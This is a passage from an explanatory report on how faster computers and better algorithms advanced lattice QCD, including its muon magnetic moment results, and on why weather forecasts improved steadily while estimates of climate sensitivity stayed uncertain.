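The wall applied to simulations with Wilson quarks, and some physicists used another type. Copying the quark equations onto a grid in the most obvious way produces 16 copies of each quark. Wilson's method removes the extra copies but breaks a symmetry of the theory. "Staggered" quarks keep four copies, and physicists correct for them by taking the fourth root of the determinant. This takes much less computing. At the time of the Berlin conference, Gottlieb estimated in *Cost of dynamical quark simulations with improved staggered quarks* that a few tens of teraflops-years should be enough to reach a spacing of 0.045 fm. Giusti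 objected that nobody knew a local theory, one in which only nearby points interact, that would produce the fourth root, so it was unclear whether the results were those of QCD.

### How algorithms took the wall down

Three changes to hybrid Monte Carlo produced most of the speedup. All three exploit differences in the size of the forces on a link and in how long each force takes to compute.

Martin Hasenbusch's mass splitting rewrites the determinant with the help of a heavier, imaginary quark:

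det M(light) = [det M(light) / det M(heavy)] × det M(heavy)

The heavy part is easy to compute, and the ratio varies less than the original determinant. The smaller variation helps because the program doesn't calculate the determinant itself but estimates the force with random auxiliary fields, and a single field gives a very noisy estimate. Schaefer (2012), in *Status and challenges of simulations with dynamical fermions*, tested the splitting with 200 MeV pions. With three fields instead of one, the average force hardly changed, but the energy error along the path fluctuated much less, so the steps could be about ten times longer.

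Lüscher's domain decomposition cuts the grid into blocks. The determinant then becomes a product of one factor for each block and a remainder that connects the blocks. Processors can handle the blocks separately, with little communication. The remainder takes the most computing but exerts only a weak force.

With multiple time steps, the program recalculates each force only as often as necessary. The gluon force is strong and quick to compute, so the program recalculates it at every small step. The long-distance quark force is weak and slow to compute, and Ukawa says its steps can be 10 to 50 times longer.

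By 2006 Giusti could report a new formula, here for 100 configurations:

cost ≈ k × (20 MeV / m) × (L / 3 fm)⁵ × (0.1 fm / a)⁶ teraflops-years

In this formula, m is the average mass of the up and down quarks, and k is 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the version of Wilson's quarks. The exponent of the quark mass is 1, down from 3 in the Berlin formula, and the constant in front is roughly 100 times smaller. The table applies both formulas to 100 configurations in a 3 fm box with a spacing of 0.1 fm, assuming k = 0.05 and a real quark mass of 3.5 MeV. The comparison is accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

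| Pion mass in the simulation | Berlin formula, 2001 (teraflops-years) | New formula, 2006 (teraflops-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 420 MeV | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 280 MeV | 5 | 0.07 |
| 140 MeV (real) | 330 | 0.3 |

The computing needed to simulate pions at their real mass fell about a thousandfold in five years, a gain that would have taken about fifteen years from better hardware alone. The last row is an extrapolation, because the runs behind the 2006 formula used much heavier quarks. For the masses physicists were simulating at the time, Onogi estimates a 20- to 30-fold reduction. Jansen is also less certain about the mass exponent, giving a range of 1 to 2. But the extrapolation was right about the direction of the change, and by 2008 some groups were starting simulations at or very close to the real pion mass.

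Jansen contrasts this with a forecast from a 1989 symposium on Capri that lattice calculations would need both 100 million times more computing power and spectacular new algorithms before they could be useful to experimenters. Researchers developed such algorithms, and the machines that ran realistic simulations in 2008 were only about 10,000 times faster than those of 1989.

### Critical slowing down

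Finer grids still took a lot of computing time. A program generates each configuration by modifying the previous one, so it must make many updates to get one that is statistically independent. The number of updates needed grows as the grid spacing shrinks, an effect called critical slowing down.

The worst case is the topological charge, a whole number that counts how often the gluon field twists around itself. In continuous space, no smooth change in the field can alter it. In a simulation, the charge can change on a coarse grid but rarely changes on a fine one. *Topology, the Wilson flow and the HMC algorithm* (Lüscher, 2010) compared grid spacings of 0.1 and 0.07 fm in simulations without quarks. On the finer grid, the charge took nine times as many updates to become independent of its earlier value, while a measure of the field's energy took twice as many.

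He concluded that the number of updates grows at least as fast as 1/a⁵, where a is the lattice spacing. The computing time for each update also grows as about 1/a⁵, so halving the spacing could take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much computing time. He thought this estimate might be a bit pessimistic. According to Schaefer, at spacings below 0.05 fm the charge takes longer to change than a typical simulation lasts.

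A stuck simulation is dangerous because its error bars may look normal. Many quantities barely depend on the charge. *Critical slowing down and error analysis in lattice QCD simulations* (2010) found severe slowing in the charge but not in the hadron signals it tested. Lüscher's general reply to such arguments was that, without a way to estimate the effect, physicists can't tell whether their results are correct.

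One remedy is to leave the ends of the time direction open, so that charge can flow in and out. Most simulations join the two ends, which traps the charge. *Scale setting for N_f = 3+1 QCD* (2020) reports that with open ends the charge moved freely even on its finest grid, while other quantities slowed down as 1/a², which was still manageable. Combined with Lüscher's 1/a⁵ scaling for each update, this means that halving the spacing takes 128 times as much computing, the same as in the Berlin formula. The new algorithms removed most of the computing burden of light quarks but much less of the burden of fine grids.

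### Waiting for memory

Counting operations also overstates how useful the computers are. *Toward Compute-Bound Lattice-QCD Software* (Grebe, 2026) reports that the programs that solve the quark equations have historically reached only about 10% of their processors' peak speed. This is true even though lattice QCD suits parallel machines very well, because each processor can hold one part of the grid and exchange only the edges with its neighbours.

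The processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Multiplying by the quark matrix takes 1,920 operations per grid point and moves 768 to 1,824 bytes, depending on how much data the processor can keep in its own small, fast memory. That is 1 to 2.5 operations per byte, whereas a modern processor can do 10 to 30 in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so faster arithmetic alone would not speed up the multiplication.

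Grebe's program, written with help from the AI coding tool Claude Code, solves the equations for 16 or more quark fields at once, so it can fetch each link matrix once and use it for all of them. It also uses multigrid, which computes the long-distance part of the solution on a coarser grid, where far fewer numbers are needed to describe it. In tests with quark masses close to their real values, the program reached 53% of peak speed on a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory whose designers had chosen unusually fast memory for lattice QCD. It reached 24% and 29% on two other machines. On a larger grid spread over more processors, the three figures fell to 47%, 18% and 18%.

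Going from 10% to 50% without extra operations gives the same benefit as three or four years of hardware growth at the rate in Ukawa's list. The gain is largest when physicists measure many quantities on finished configurations, because all the equations share the same gluon field. It is smaller while the program is generating configurations, because the field changes at every step and there are fewer equations to solve together.

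## What did four decades of faster computers and better algorithms give lattice QCD?

Physicists published the first lattice calculations of the proton's mass in 1981 and a convincing one in 2008, by which time computers were tens of millions of times faster. Experimenters already knew the mass to many decimal places. Since then, lattice QCD has become accurate enough to calculate quantities that nobody can measure directly. Calculations of the muon's magnetism have also overturned a conclusion that physicists had drawn from experiments.

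### Weighing the proton

The first simulations, around 1980, ran on grids with about ten points on a side, on computers that did a few million operations a second. They still taught physicists something new. They showed that the constant force between distant quarks follows from the same theory as the weak coupling at high energies. Masses took much longer:

| Year | Calculation | Peak speed (teraflops) | Result |
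|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | First hadron masses | about 0.00001 | Rough estimates |
| 1993 | IBM's GF11 machine | 0.011 | Within 6% of measured masses |
| 2000 | CP-PACS in Japan | 0.6 | Up to about 10% off |
| 2008 | Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal group (BMW) | about 220 | Within a few per cent |

The first three calculations left out det M, and with it the quark–antiquark pairs. In 1993 the statistical errors were large enough to hide the effect of this omission. By 2000 more computing power had reduced them to between 1% and 3%, and the calculated masses were clearly wrong. The remaining error came from the model, and physicists could remove it only by including the pairs.

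BMW's 2008 calculation included the missing quark-antiquark pairs. The group used three measured masses as inputs and predicted nine others, after extrapolating from three grid spacings and from pions as light as 190 MeV. For the proton and neutron, whose masses are nearly equal, it found 936 MeV with an uncertainty of 33 MeV, compared with a measured average of 939 MeV. The computer was about 20,000 times faster than GF11, yet the result was only moderately closer to experiment. The main gain was that physicists could estimate every important error instead of hoping that the missing pairs did not matter.

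### Wilson's forecast

Kenneth Wilson, who invented the method, stopped working on it around 1985. He made the 1989 Capri forecast, which called for 100 million times more computing power, in a talk on quantum chemistry, a field he considered fifty years ahead of lattice QCD.

At the growth rates given by Ukawa and Jones, hardware alone would have taken 27 to 40 years to become 100 million times faster, reaching that point between 2016 and 2029. Useful results arrived earlier because the algorithms improved so much. Wilson was too pessimistic about the date but right that lattice QCD also needed much better algorithms.

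Wilson later changed his mind about the outlook. In *The Origins of Lattice Gauge Theory*, a talk for the thirtieth anniversary of his 1974 paper, he called the prospects "considerably rosier" than when he had left the field. He credited better algorithms, faster computers and a larger research effort, but worried that too few physicists were working on other ways of solving QCD.

### How much of it was discovery?

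The calculated hadron masses matched values that were already known. This was valuable confirmation, because nobody had previously shown that QCD gives the right masses. Predictions made before a measurement are rarer. In 2004 lattice physicists predicted a mass of about 6,304 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 20 MeV, for the B_c meson, a particle made of two different heavy quarks. Experimenters at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, soon measured 6,287 MeV.

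Simulation has also let physicists study conditions that are hard to study in a laboratory. In 2006 a group that included several later BMW members showed that hot matter changes smoothly into free quarks and gluons, rather than abruptly, as water boils into steam. Later calculations put the temperature of this change near 1.8 trillion degrees. The whole early universe went through the same transition.

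But most of the field's results are numbers that other physicists need to interpret their measurements. A pion or kaon's decay rate depends on two unknowns, the strength of the weak force between its quarks and a "decay constant" that describes how the strong force binds them. Experimenters can measure only the combination of the two. If a lattice calculation supplies the decay constant, they can work out the strength of the weak force.

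An international panel, the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), reviews such results and averages those that meet its quality criteria. Its 2024 review gives the ratio of the kaon's decay constant to the pion's with an uncertainty of about 0.2%, and the strength of the strong force at a standard energy with one of about 0.6%. According to CERN Courier's *How strong is the strong interaction?* (2026), a newer lattice calculation has reduced the uncertainty in the strong force's strength to 0.5%.

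### The muon's magnetism

The best example of simulation changing a conclusion concerns the muon, a particle like the electron but 207 times heavier. A muon behaves like a magnet, and a number g describes its strength. Without quantum fluctuations g would be exactly 2, but particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise it by about 0.1%. Physicists report this difference using the anomaly a = (g − 2)/2. Undiscovered particles would also change the anomaly, so a difference between its measured and calculated values could reveal them.

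In a review of muon physics, Gorringe (2026) gives the measured value of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment as 116,592,071.5 × 10⁻¹¹, with an uncertainty of 14.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Electromagnetism accounts for about 99.994% of the calculated value, and theorists know that part extremely well. Most of the uncertainty in the calculation comes from hadronic vacuum polarisation, the effect of short-lived quarks and gluons. This effect contributes only about 7,000 × 10⁻¹¹ to the calculated value.

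For decades theorists worked out this term from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce hadrons. Lattice physicists calculate it from QCD instead:

a(hadronic) = α² ∫ K(t) C(t) dt

The simulation computes C(t), which measures how strongly the quarks' electric current at one moment is correlated with the current a time t later. K(t) is a known function that depends on the muon's properties, and α is the strength of electromagnetism, about 1/137.

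The two methods gave different answers. The Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, an international group of theorists, used collider data for its 2020 estimate (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*). The 2025 update, which has the same title, used an average of lattice results (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025). The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations separate the full prediction from the measurement. Physicists usually require five to announce a discovery.

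| Source of the hadronic term | Hadronic term (× 10⁻¹¹) | Gap to the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Collider data, 2020 | 6931 ± 40 | 5.8 |
| Lattice average, 2025 | 7132 ± 61 | 0.6 |
| Lattice with some collider data, 2026 | 7151 ± 34 | 0.5 |

A 3% increase in one small term removed most of the apparent evidence for new physics. The larger error bar of the 2025 estimate explains little of the change. Even with that error bar, the gap would still be about four standard deviations if the prediction had stayed at its 2020 value.

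### From 2.7% to half a per cent

Lattice results were too imprecise to matter in this dispute until BMW reached an uncertainty of 0.8% in 2020. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group reduced the uncertainty. Its 2017 result had an uncertainty 3.4 times larger, mostly because the simulated box was only 6 fm wide. Extra simulations in an 11 fm box removed most of that error. To reduce the smaller errors that remained, the group also had to improve its sampling, its conversion from grid units to physical ones, and its treatment of electromagnetism and of the difference between up and down quarks.

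In 2024 BMW added a finer grid, with a spacing of 0.048 fm and about 400 million points. It also split the integral into ranges of t, because the main source of error is the grid spacing at short times, and the box size and random noise at long times. Together these changes made the result another 1.6 times more precise.

### Why the physicists hid the answer from themselves

Both possible answers were well known by 2024, and the physicists still had many choices to make. For example, they had to extrapolate to zero grid spacing, and several formulas fitted the data. Someone who knows the expected answer may keep looking for mistakes while the result looks wrong and stop when it looks right.

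BMW therefore multiplied its data by random numbers that the analysts did not know, and removed them only when the analysis was final and the paper nearly finished. The analysts also avoided picking a single favourite fit. They combined many, giving each one the weight

w = exp[−½(χ² + 2n_par − n_data)]

Here χ² measures how badly the formula misses the data, n_par is the number of adjustable parameters and n_data is the number of data points. A fit gets less weight if it misses the data, uses extra parameters or leaves out points. Disagreement between the fits increases the final error bar. The result was 1.5 standard deviations above BMW's 2020 value, and so further from the old collider estimate.

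Blinding protects against bias but not against a mistake in the method, which only another group is likely to find. Groups in Mainz and the RBC/UKQCD collaboration got compatible results with larger uncertainties. The groups put quarks on the grid in different ways, so their grid errors should differ. Many groups have also calculated the part of the integral between 0.4 and 1.0 fm, where lattice errors are smallest, and their results agree very well.

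Other apparent confirmations are less independent. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated the next, much smaller hadronic term to 0.6% precision and found a 4.6-standard-deviation conflict with older collider-based values. But they used the same type of correlation, C(t), from the same family of simulations as Mainz's main result, so an error in those simulations could affect both.

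### The colliders disagree with one another

The lattice results now conflict with some of the collider data. *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes this conflict as a new puzzle, created as an older one was apparently solved. About 73% of the hadronic term comes from collisions that produce two pions. Five experiments have measured these collisions with a claimed precision of better than 1%, but their results differ by a few per cent. The Theory Initiative gave up combining them after CMD-3 in Novosibirsk produced a high result.

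A new measurement from BaBar, an experiment in California that stopped taking data in 2008, supports the lattice calculations. In *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section*, Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2026) analysed the full data set and separated pions from muons by the angles at which they fly apart, rather than identifying each particle as they had in 2009. They hid the result with six secret factors until the checks were complete. It agrees with CMD-3 and recent lattice calculations, but differs by 4.2 standard deviations from the result of KLOE, an Italian experiment, and by 3.0 from that of China's BESIII.

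One possible cause of the conflict is another simulation, Phokhara, which experimenters use to correct for extra photons that the colliding particles emit. Lees and colleagues report that it predicts about 25% too many single extra photons close to the beam and none of the events with two extra photons. BaBar's method hardly depends on these predictions, but KLOE relied heavily on the program. Nobody has shown that this explains the whole difference.

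The 2026 result in the table avoids the dispute by combining both methods. BMW and a group of collider-data specialists, DMZ, used lattice QCD for times up to 2.8 fm and collider data for later times. The later times contribute less than 5% of the term but much of the lattice error, and their contribution depends mostly on low-energy collisions, where the experiments agree. CNRS's *Reconciling the Standard Model with the muon anomaly* says the combination is more precise than either method alone could be. The best value is therefore no longer a pure simulation, and the two groups are still trying to explain the conflict at higher energies.

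### What more computing power cannot reach

Physicists still cannot use lattice QCD to determine what the core of a neutron star is made of, because of the sign problem. Random sampling needs positive weights, but in matter with many more quarks than antiquarks, det M becomes complex, which makes the weight complex too.

A program can sample with the size of the weight and put its phase, θ, back into the average afterwards:

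⟨O⟩ = ⟨O e^(iθ)⟩ / ⟨e^(iθ)⟩

The contributions now largely cancel, and the average phase in the denominator shrinks exponentially as the volume grows. Suppose it is 0.1 in a small box. Measuring it to 1% requires a statistical error of 0.001, and so about a million independent configurations. A box twice as wide has eight times the volume, so the average phase falls to 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸, and measuring it to 1% requires 10²⁰ configurations. If computing power grew a thousandfold per decade, it would take more than 45 years before physicists could double the width of the box.

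Physicists can get around the sign problem at low densities by simulating matter with equal numbers of quarks and antiquarks and extrapolating. In 2005 Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese proved that a method that efficiently solved every sign problem would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. A method specific to QCD could still exist, but building faster computers will not produce it.

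Simulations of ordinary nuclei have a milder version of this problem. Aarts, Bali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* that the signal from protons and neutrons fades much faster with time than the noise does. By a standard estimate, the signal-to-noise ratio for one proton falls about 40-fold for each extra femtometre of time, so keeping the same precision takes about 1,600 times as many samples. The exponent in this decay grows with the number of protons and neutrons in the nucleus.

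### Machines built for one equation

Physicists helped design faster computers. A team from Columbia University, IBM and other institutions built QCDOC ("QCD on a chip"), which put a processor, memory and network connections on one chip and linked about 12,000 of these chips into a machine with a peak speed of roughly 10 teraflops. Alan Gara, who had built lattice machines at Columbia, became chief architect of IBM's Blue Gene, which used the same kind of processor and also connected each chip directly to its neighbours. Blue Gene/L was the world's fastest computer from late 2004 until 2008, and BMW ran its hadron mass calculation on Blue Gene machines.

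Lattice QCD's hardware and algorithms were also useful in other fields. Scientists in many fields used Blue Gene, and statisticians use the hybrid Monte Carlo algorithm under the name Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Counting only lattice QCD results therefore understates what the field produced.

Physicists now mostly use general-purpose supercomputers with graphics processors. For one widely used program, Aarts and colleagues report a tenfold gain from better equation solvers and another tenfold reduction in machine time from graphics processors. But chipmakers now design these processors mainly for AI, which needs less precise arithmetic than lattice QCD. In their 2026 wish list, the physicists ask for faster memory and networks, reliable high-precision arithmetic, a ten-year plan for European supercomputers, and permanent jobs for the specialists who maintain the programs. They give no total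 number of operations. AI may also help with the sampling, but most work on generating configurations with neural networks still concerns models with fewer than four dimensions.

### Steady or accelerating?

Computing power grew steadily, but the results improved in steps. For almost thirty years, much of the added power went into calculations whose model error was unknown. The largest step came between about 2004 and 2008, when better algorithms and faster machines made it practical to include light quark–antiquark pairs. Within a few years, lattice QCD became a dependable source of numbers for other physicists. This must have felt like acceleration to people in the field.

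The muon results show no acceleration since then. BMW's precision improved 3.4-fold between 2017 and 2020 but only 1.6-fold in the following four years, because removing the largest error left several smaller ones of similar size. The uncertainty of the hadronic term still has to fall from 34 to about 15 units to match the precision of the muon measurement. If random sampling were the only source of error, that would take more than five times as many configurations. The errors from the grid and the box also have to shrink, and halving the grid spacing takes roughly a hundred times as much computing.

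## Why did weather forecasts improve steadily while climate sensitivity stayed uncertain?

Weather forecasters and climate scientists use the same equations, and often the same programs and supercomputers. Since the early 1980s, weather forecasts have gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Climate scientists were much slower to narrow their estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. A US panel put it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1979, and the official range was the same in 2013. Forecasters made faster progress in large part because they find out within days whether they were right.

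### Cells and rules of thumb

The equations describe how wind, pressure, density and temperature change. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) traces the idea of forecasting with them to about 1900. Nobody can solve the equations exactly, so a program divides the atmosphere into cells, stores one value of each quantity per cell and calculates the changes a few minutes at a time. In 2015 the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had two million columns of cells, each 16 km wide, and produced a ten-day forecast in 1,440 ten-minute steps.

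Most clouds are smaller than that. The program has to estimate their combined effect from the averages it stores for each cell, using a rule that modellers call a parameterization. One classic rule gives the share of a cell that clouds cover:

cloud cover = 1 − √((1 − h) / (1 − h꜀))

Here h is the average relative humidity in the cell, and h꜀ is the average humidity at which clouds first appear in it. When h is 95%, clouds cover 50% of the cell if h꜀ is 80%, but 42% if h꜀ is 85%. No law of physics fixes h꜀, so modellers choose a value that produces realistic clouds. Modern rules are more elaborate but still contain adjustable numbers. Other parameterizations represent thunderstorms, turbulence and the drag of small hills.

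A finer grid lets the program calculate more of this directly. Halving the horizontal spacing quadruples the number of columns and requires halving the time step, so the calculation takes eight times as much computing. Halving the height of the layers too would make it sixteen times. Going from 100 km to 1 km takes 100 × 100 times as many columns and 100 times as many steps, or a million times as much computing. Bauer and colleagues say that computing power has grown tenfold every five years since the 1980s. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take thirty years.

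Climate models also have to run for much longer. A century is about 3,650 times as long as a ten-day forecast. The computing needed for a simulation falls with roughly the cube of the cell width, so simulating a century with the same amount of computing requires cells about 15 times as wide. Climate modellers therefore rely more heavily on parameterizations than forecasters do, even on the same machine.

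### A day per decade

Forecasters often measure skill by how well they predict the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. They correlate the predicted departures from normal with the actual ones, and consider a forecast useful if the correlation is above 60%. ECMWF originally aimed to forecast four to ten days ahead. According to WMO's *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, its ten-day forecasts reached this standard in February 2010.

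Forecasts improved steadily rather than at an accelerating rate partly because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting conditions grow. If errors doubled every two days, halving the starting error would extend useful forecasts by two days, and extending them by another two would require halving it again. Forecasters therefore have to reduce the starting error exponentially to add days at a constant rate.

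To reduce the starting error, they use data assimilation, which combines a recent forecast with new observations. The version called 4D-Var looks for the starting state x₀ that minimises this sum, written here for a single quantity:

J = (x₀ − x_f)² / σ_f² + Σ (yᵢ − H(xᵢ))² / σᵢ²

The earlier forecast is x_f, with a typical error of σ_f. Each observation yᵢ has a typical error of σᵢ, and H(xᵢ) is what the instrument would have measured if the model were right at that moment. Suppose the forecast is 10 °C with an error of 1 °C, and a thermometer at the starting time reads 13 °C with an error of 2 °C. The best estimate is then 10.6 °C, closer to the forecast because its error is smaller. H matters most for satellites, which measure radiation rather than temperature. The program calculates the radiation its model atmosphere would emit and adjusts that atmosphere until the calculated and measured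 radiation agree.

ECMWF adopted 4D-Var in November 1997 and soon began to use more raw satellite data. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) reports that within four years the error of ECMWF's one-day forecasts fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the northern hemisphere and from 19.7 to 10.7 metres in the southern. The south has more ocean and fewer weather stations, so it had more to gain from satellites. ECMWF had tested each change before introducing it, and the improvements in those tests added up to almost exactly the improvement in the real forecasts. This rules out a run of unusually predictable weather as the main cause.

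It is hard to determine how much each cause contributed to thirty years of progress in weather forecasting. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, used forecasts for past dates that all came from the same model and assimilation system, so any improvement over time had to come from the observations. They concluded that better models, including finer grids, contributed most, better starting conditions contributed a lot around 2000, and additional observations contributed less.

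But all of those forecasts date from the satellite era. In a similar set going back to 1940, ECMWF (2023) found that skill in the southern hemisphere was far lower before 1979, for lack of satellite data. The first weather satellites evidently improved forecasts there a great deal, even if later additions helped less.

Nobody has cleanly measured what percentage of the improvement in weather forecasts came from computing power. Forecasters use it for finer grids, but also for data assimilation, which runs the model repeatedly to find the best starting state. A better model in turn makes it possible to use more observations. Forecast errors fell as computing power grew, but we can't separate these causes from that correlation alone.

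### Thousands of tests

ECMWF makes its main forecast twice a day, or more than 7,000 times a decade, and can check each one against the observed weather within about two weeks. Forecasters need that many tests because most improvements are small. ECMWF (2026) reports that its physics-based temperature forecasts improve by about 1% a year on average, which is too little to detect in a handful of forecasts.

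Quick checks also help forecasters find the causes of their errors. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe was badly off. Bauer and colleagues describe how researchers traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When the researchers reran the forecast and kept that region close to its real state, the error over Europe fell by about half. Researchers can't yet trace the error in a climate projection for 2100 this way, because they don't know what the error is.

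### Why clouds matter so much

A simple energy budget shows why climate sensitivity is hard to calculate. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, write it like this:

C dT/dt = F − λT

T is the warming so far, and C is the heat needed to warm the climate, mainly the ocean, by one degree. F is the extra heating from greenhouse gases, about 4 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide. λ is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. The warming stops when λT equals F, so climate sensitivity is about 4/λ.

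Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would cause slightly more than 1 °C of warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice leave a darker surface. Both effects reduce λ and increase the warming. Clouds can increase or reduce the warming. More low clouds would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while higher clouds would trap more heat (Hausfather 2018, *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*).

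Suppose λ is 1.33, which gives a sensitivity of 3 °C. If the cloud rules are wrong by 0.4 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, the true sensitivity could be 2.3 or 4.3 °C. That error is less than 0.2% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. A model with that error could still make good weather forecasts.

### More detailed models, wider disagreement

The 1979 panel, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, worked from two early climate models. It kept their average and widened the range to allow for processes the models left out. Since then, modelling groups around the world have run the same experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). *Increased warming in latest generation of climate models likely caused by clouds* (2020), a release from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, compares the project's fifth and sixth rounds. The table also includes three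 estimates that are not simply the spread of the models.

| Estimate | Climate sensitivity (°C) | Meaning of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | Expert judgement, no stated probability |
| CMIP5 models | 2.1 to 4.7 | Lowest and highest model |
| UN climate panel (IPCC), 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | At least a 66% chance |
| CMIP6 models | 1.8 to 5.6 | Lowest and highest model |
| Combined evidence, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9 | 66% chance |

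The CMIP6 models used more computing power and represented clouds in more detail than the CMIP5 models, but their estimates of climate sensitivity varied more. The average estimate also rose, from 3.2 to 3.7 °C. Clouds and their interactions with small particles in the air seem to be the main reason.

In *Sensitive but unclassified*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020) discusses one possible reason some models became more sensitive. Satellites had shown that cold clouds contain more liquid water and less ice than modellers had assumed. As the climate warms, ice in clouds turns to droplets, which reflect more sunlight and slow the warming. With less ice to begin with, this effect is weaker, so correcting the clouds can raise a model's sensitivity. But some models with the same correction became only slightly more sensitive, so the correction cannot be the whole explanation.

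The British model's new treatment of clouds and particles also improved its short-range weather forecasts, and some commentators took this as evidence for its high sensitivity. Schmidt disagreed, because nobody had shown that this forecasting skill depends on climate sensitivity. He also pointed to studies in which many of the most sensitive models warmed faster than the real world had since about 1990. Testing a climate model on weather forecasts can expose some of its mistakes, but a good forecast doesn't establish how the model's clouds will respond to decades of warming.

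Scientists won't be able to test estimates of climate sensitivity directly any time soon. Gerald Meehl, who led the comparison of the CMIP models, calls climate sensitivity "an unmeasurable quantity". Even if carbon dioxide doubled in a few decades, the deep ocean would take far longer to warm, and other gases and particles would also be changing the temperature.

### How the range finally narrowed

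Steven Sherwood, Mark Webb and 23 colleagues made the largest advance in 2020 by relying less on the models' own answers. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, asked how well each possible value of the sensitivity, S, fits three kinds of evidence:

P(S given all evidence) ∝ P(S) × P(clouds and other processes | S) × P(recorded warming | S) × P(ancient climates | S)

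P(S) is the prior, the probability of each value before considering the evidence. Each of the other three factors is the probability of one body of evidence if S were the true sensitivity. If the three were independent and each made one value five times less likely relative to another, together they would make it 125 times less likely. The team found that a sensitivity below 2 °C is difficult to reconcile with any of the three bodies of evidence. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C comes from the last ice age, because the Earth would have cooled more than it did if it were that sensitive.

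The likely range was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, less than half as wide as Charney's. Under other reasonable assumptions, it stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC adopted a range close to the narrower one in 2021, although the range across climate models had just widened.

Researchers still needed climate models to work out what the evidence should look like for each value of S. The record of recent warming is one example. Hausfather describes a test in which researchers applied the usual method for estimating sensitivity from that record to histories simulated by climate models. The method gave an average of 2.3 °C, but the models' true average was 3.1 °C. The pattern of warming across the oceans affects clouds, and the pattern so far may differ from the eventual one. Sherwood and colleagues allowed for this effect but warn that an error in the models could affect all three kinds of evidence at once.

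Later studies have claimed still narrower ranges. Sherwood and Forest do not accept them, because each study picks one plausible set of assumptions and leaves out the uncertainty about that choice. Sherwood is defending his own assessment, but he and Forest also admit that switching between two priors that both have supporters moved one end of its range as much as leaving out an entire line of evidence.

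### Was the 1979 range too confident?

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, argues that researchers did learn something in the first four decades. He told Hausfather that Charney's panel knew so little that its estimate of the uncertainty was "way, way too small". If he is right, the range should have been much wider in 1979, and forty years of research made the original numbers defensible. His view is plausible, since the panel had two crude models and hardly any other evidence, but it can't be proved because the panel never said how likely the true value was to fall inside its range.

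Climate models did get other things right. They predicted that water vapour would increase as the air warmed, and satellites have confirmed it. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, which later measurements confirmed. In 2020 Hausfather and three co-authors checked 17 projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once they corrected for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences.

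Those projections were easier to get right than climate sensitivity because warming over a few decades depends less on slow feedbacks. Regional patterns are harder to project, and Sherwood and Forest note that current models are still poor at reproducing recent warming in the Arctic and Antarctic and the temperature difference between the eastern and western Pacific.

### Would one-kilometre cells be enough?

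Forecasters are still refining their grids. ECMWF's main physics-based model now has 9 km cells, and *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that a 4.4 km version scores higher. Climate modellers hope that cells of about 1 km will let them calculate large storm clouds directly instead of using a rule.

Computers are getting close to making century-long climate simulations practical at about 1 km resolution. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025), Daniel Klocke and colleagues described a model with 1.25 km cells that simulated about 146 days of climate per day of computing on more than 20,000 Nvidia chips. At that speed, simulating a century would still take eight months on one of the world's largest computers, and estimating climate sensitivity takes more than one run.

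Such grids will not remove model error in clouds. Bauer and colleagues warned that small rising plumes of air may need parameterizations even at 1 km, and that it was unclear how much the finer grid would improve predictions. Droplets and ice crystals are far too small for any global grid to resolve. Sherwood and Forest expect high-resolution models to help mainly by showing where coarser ones go wrong.

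### Learning the weather from past weather

Machine-learned weather models replace the equations with a neural network, which takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Repeating this 40 times gives a ten-day forecast.

Most of these networks learn from ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis that maps the atmosphere for every hour since 1940 on a 31 km grid. To make a reanalysis, researchers apply a single modern assimilation system to decades of old observations. This keeps the record consistent, whereas ECMWF's everyday forecasting model changes once or twice a year, which could leave artificial jumps (ECMWF, 2026). A physics-based model fills the gaps between observations, so *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) describes most machine-learned models as indirect blends of data and physics. Most of these models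 also need data assimilation to supply the starting conditions for each new forecast.

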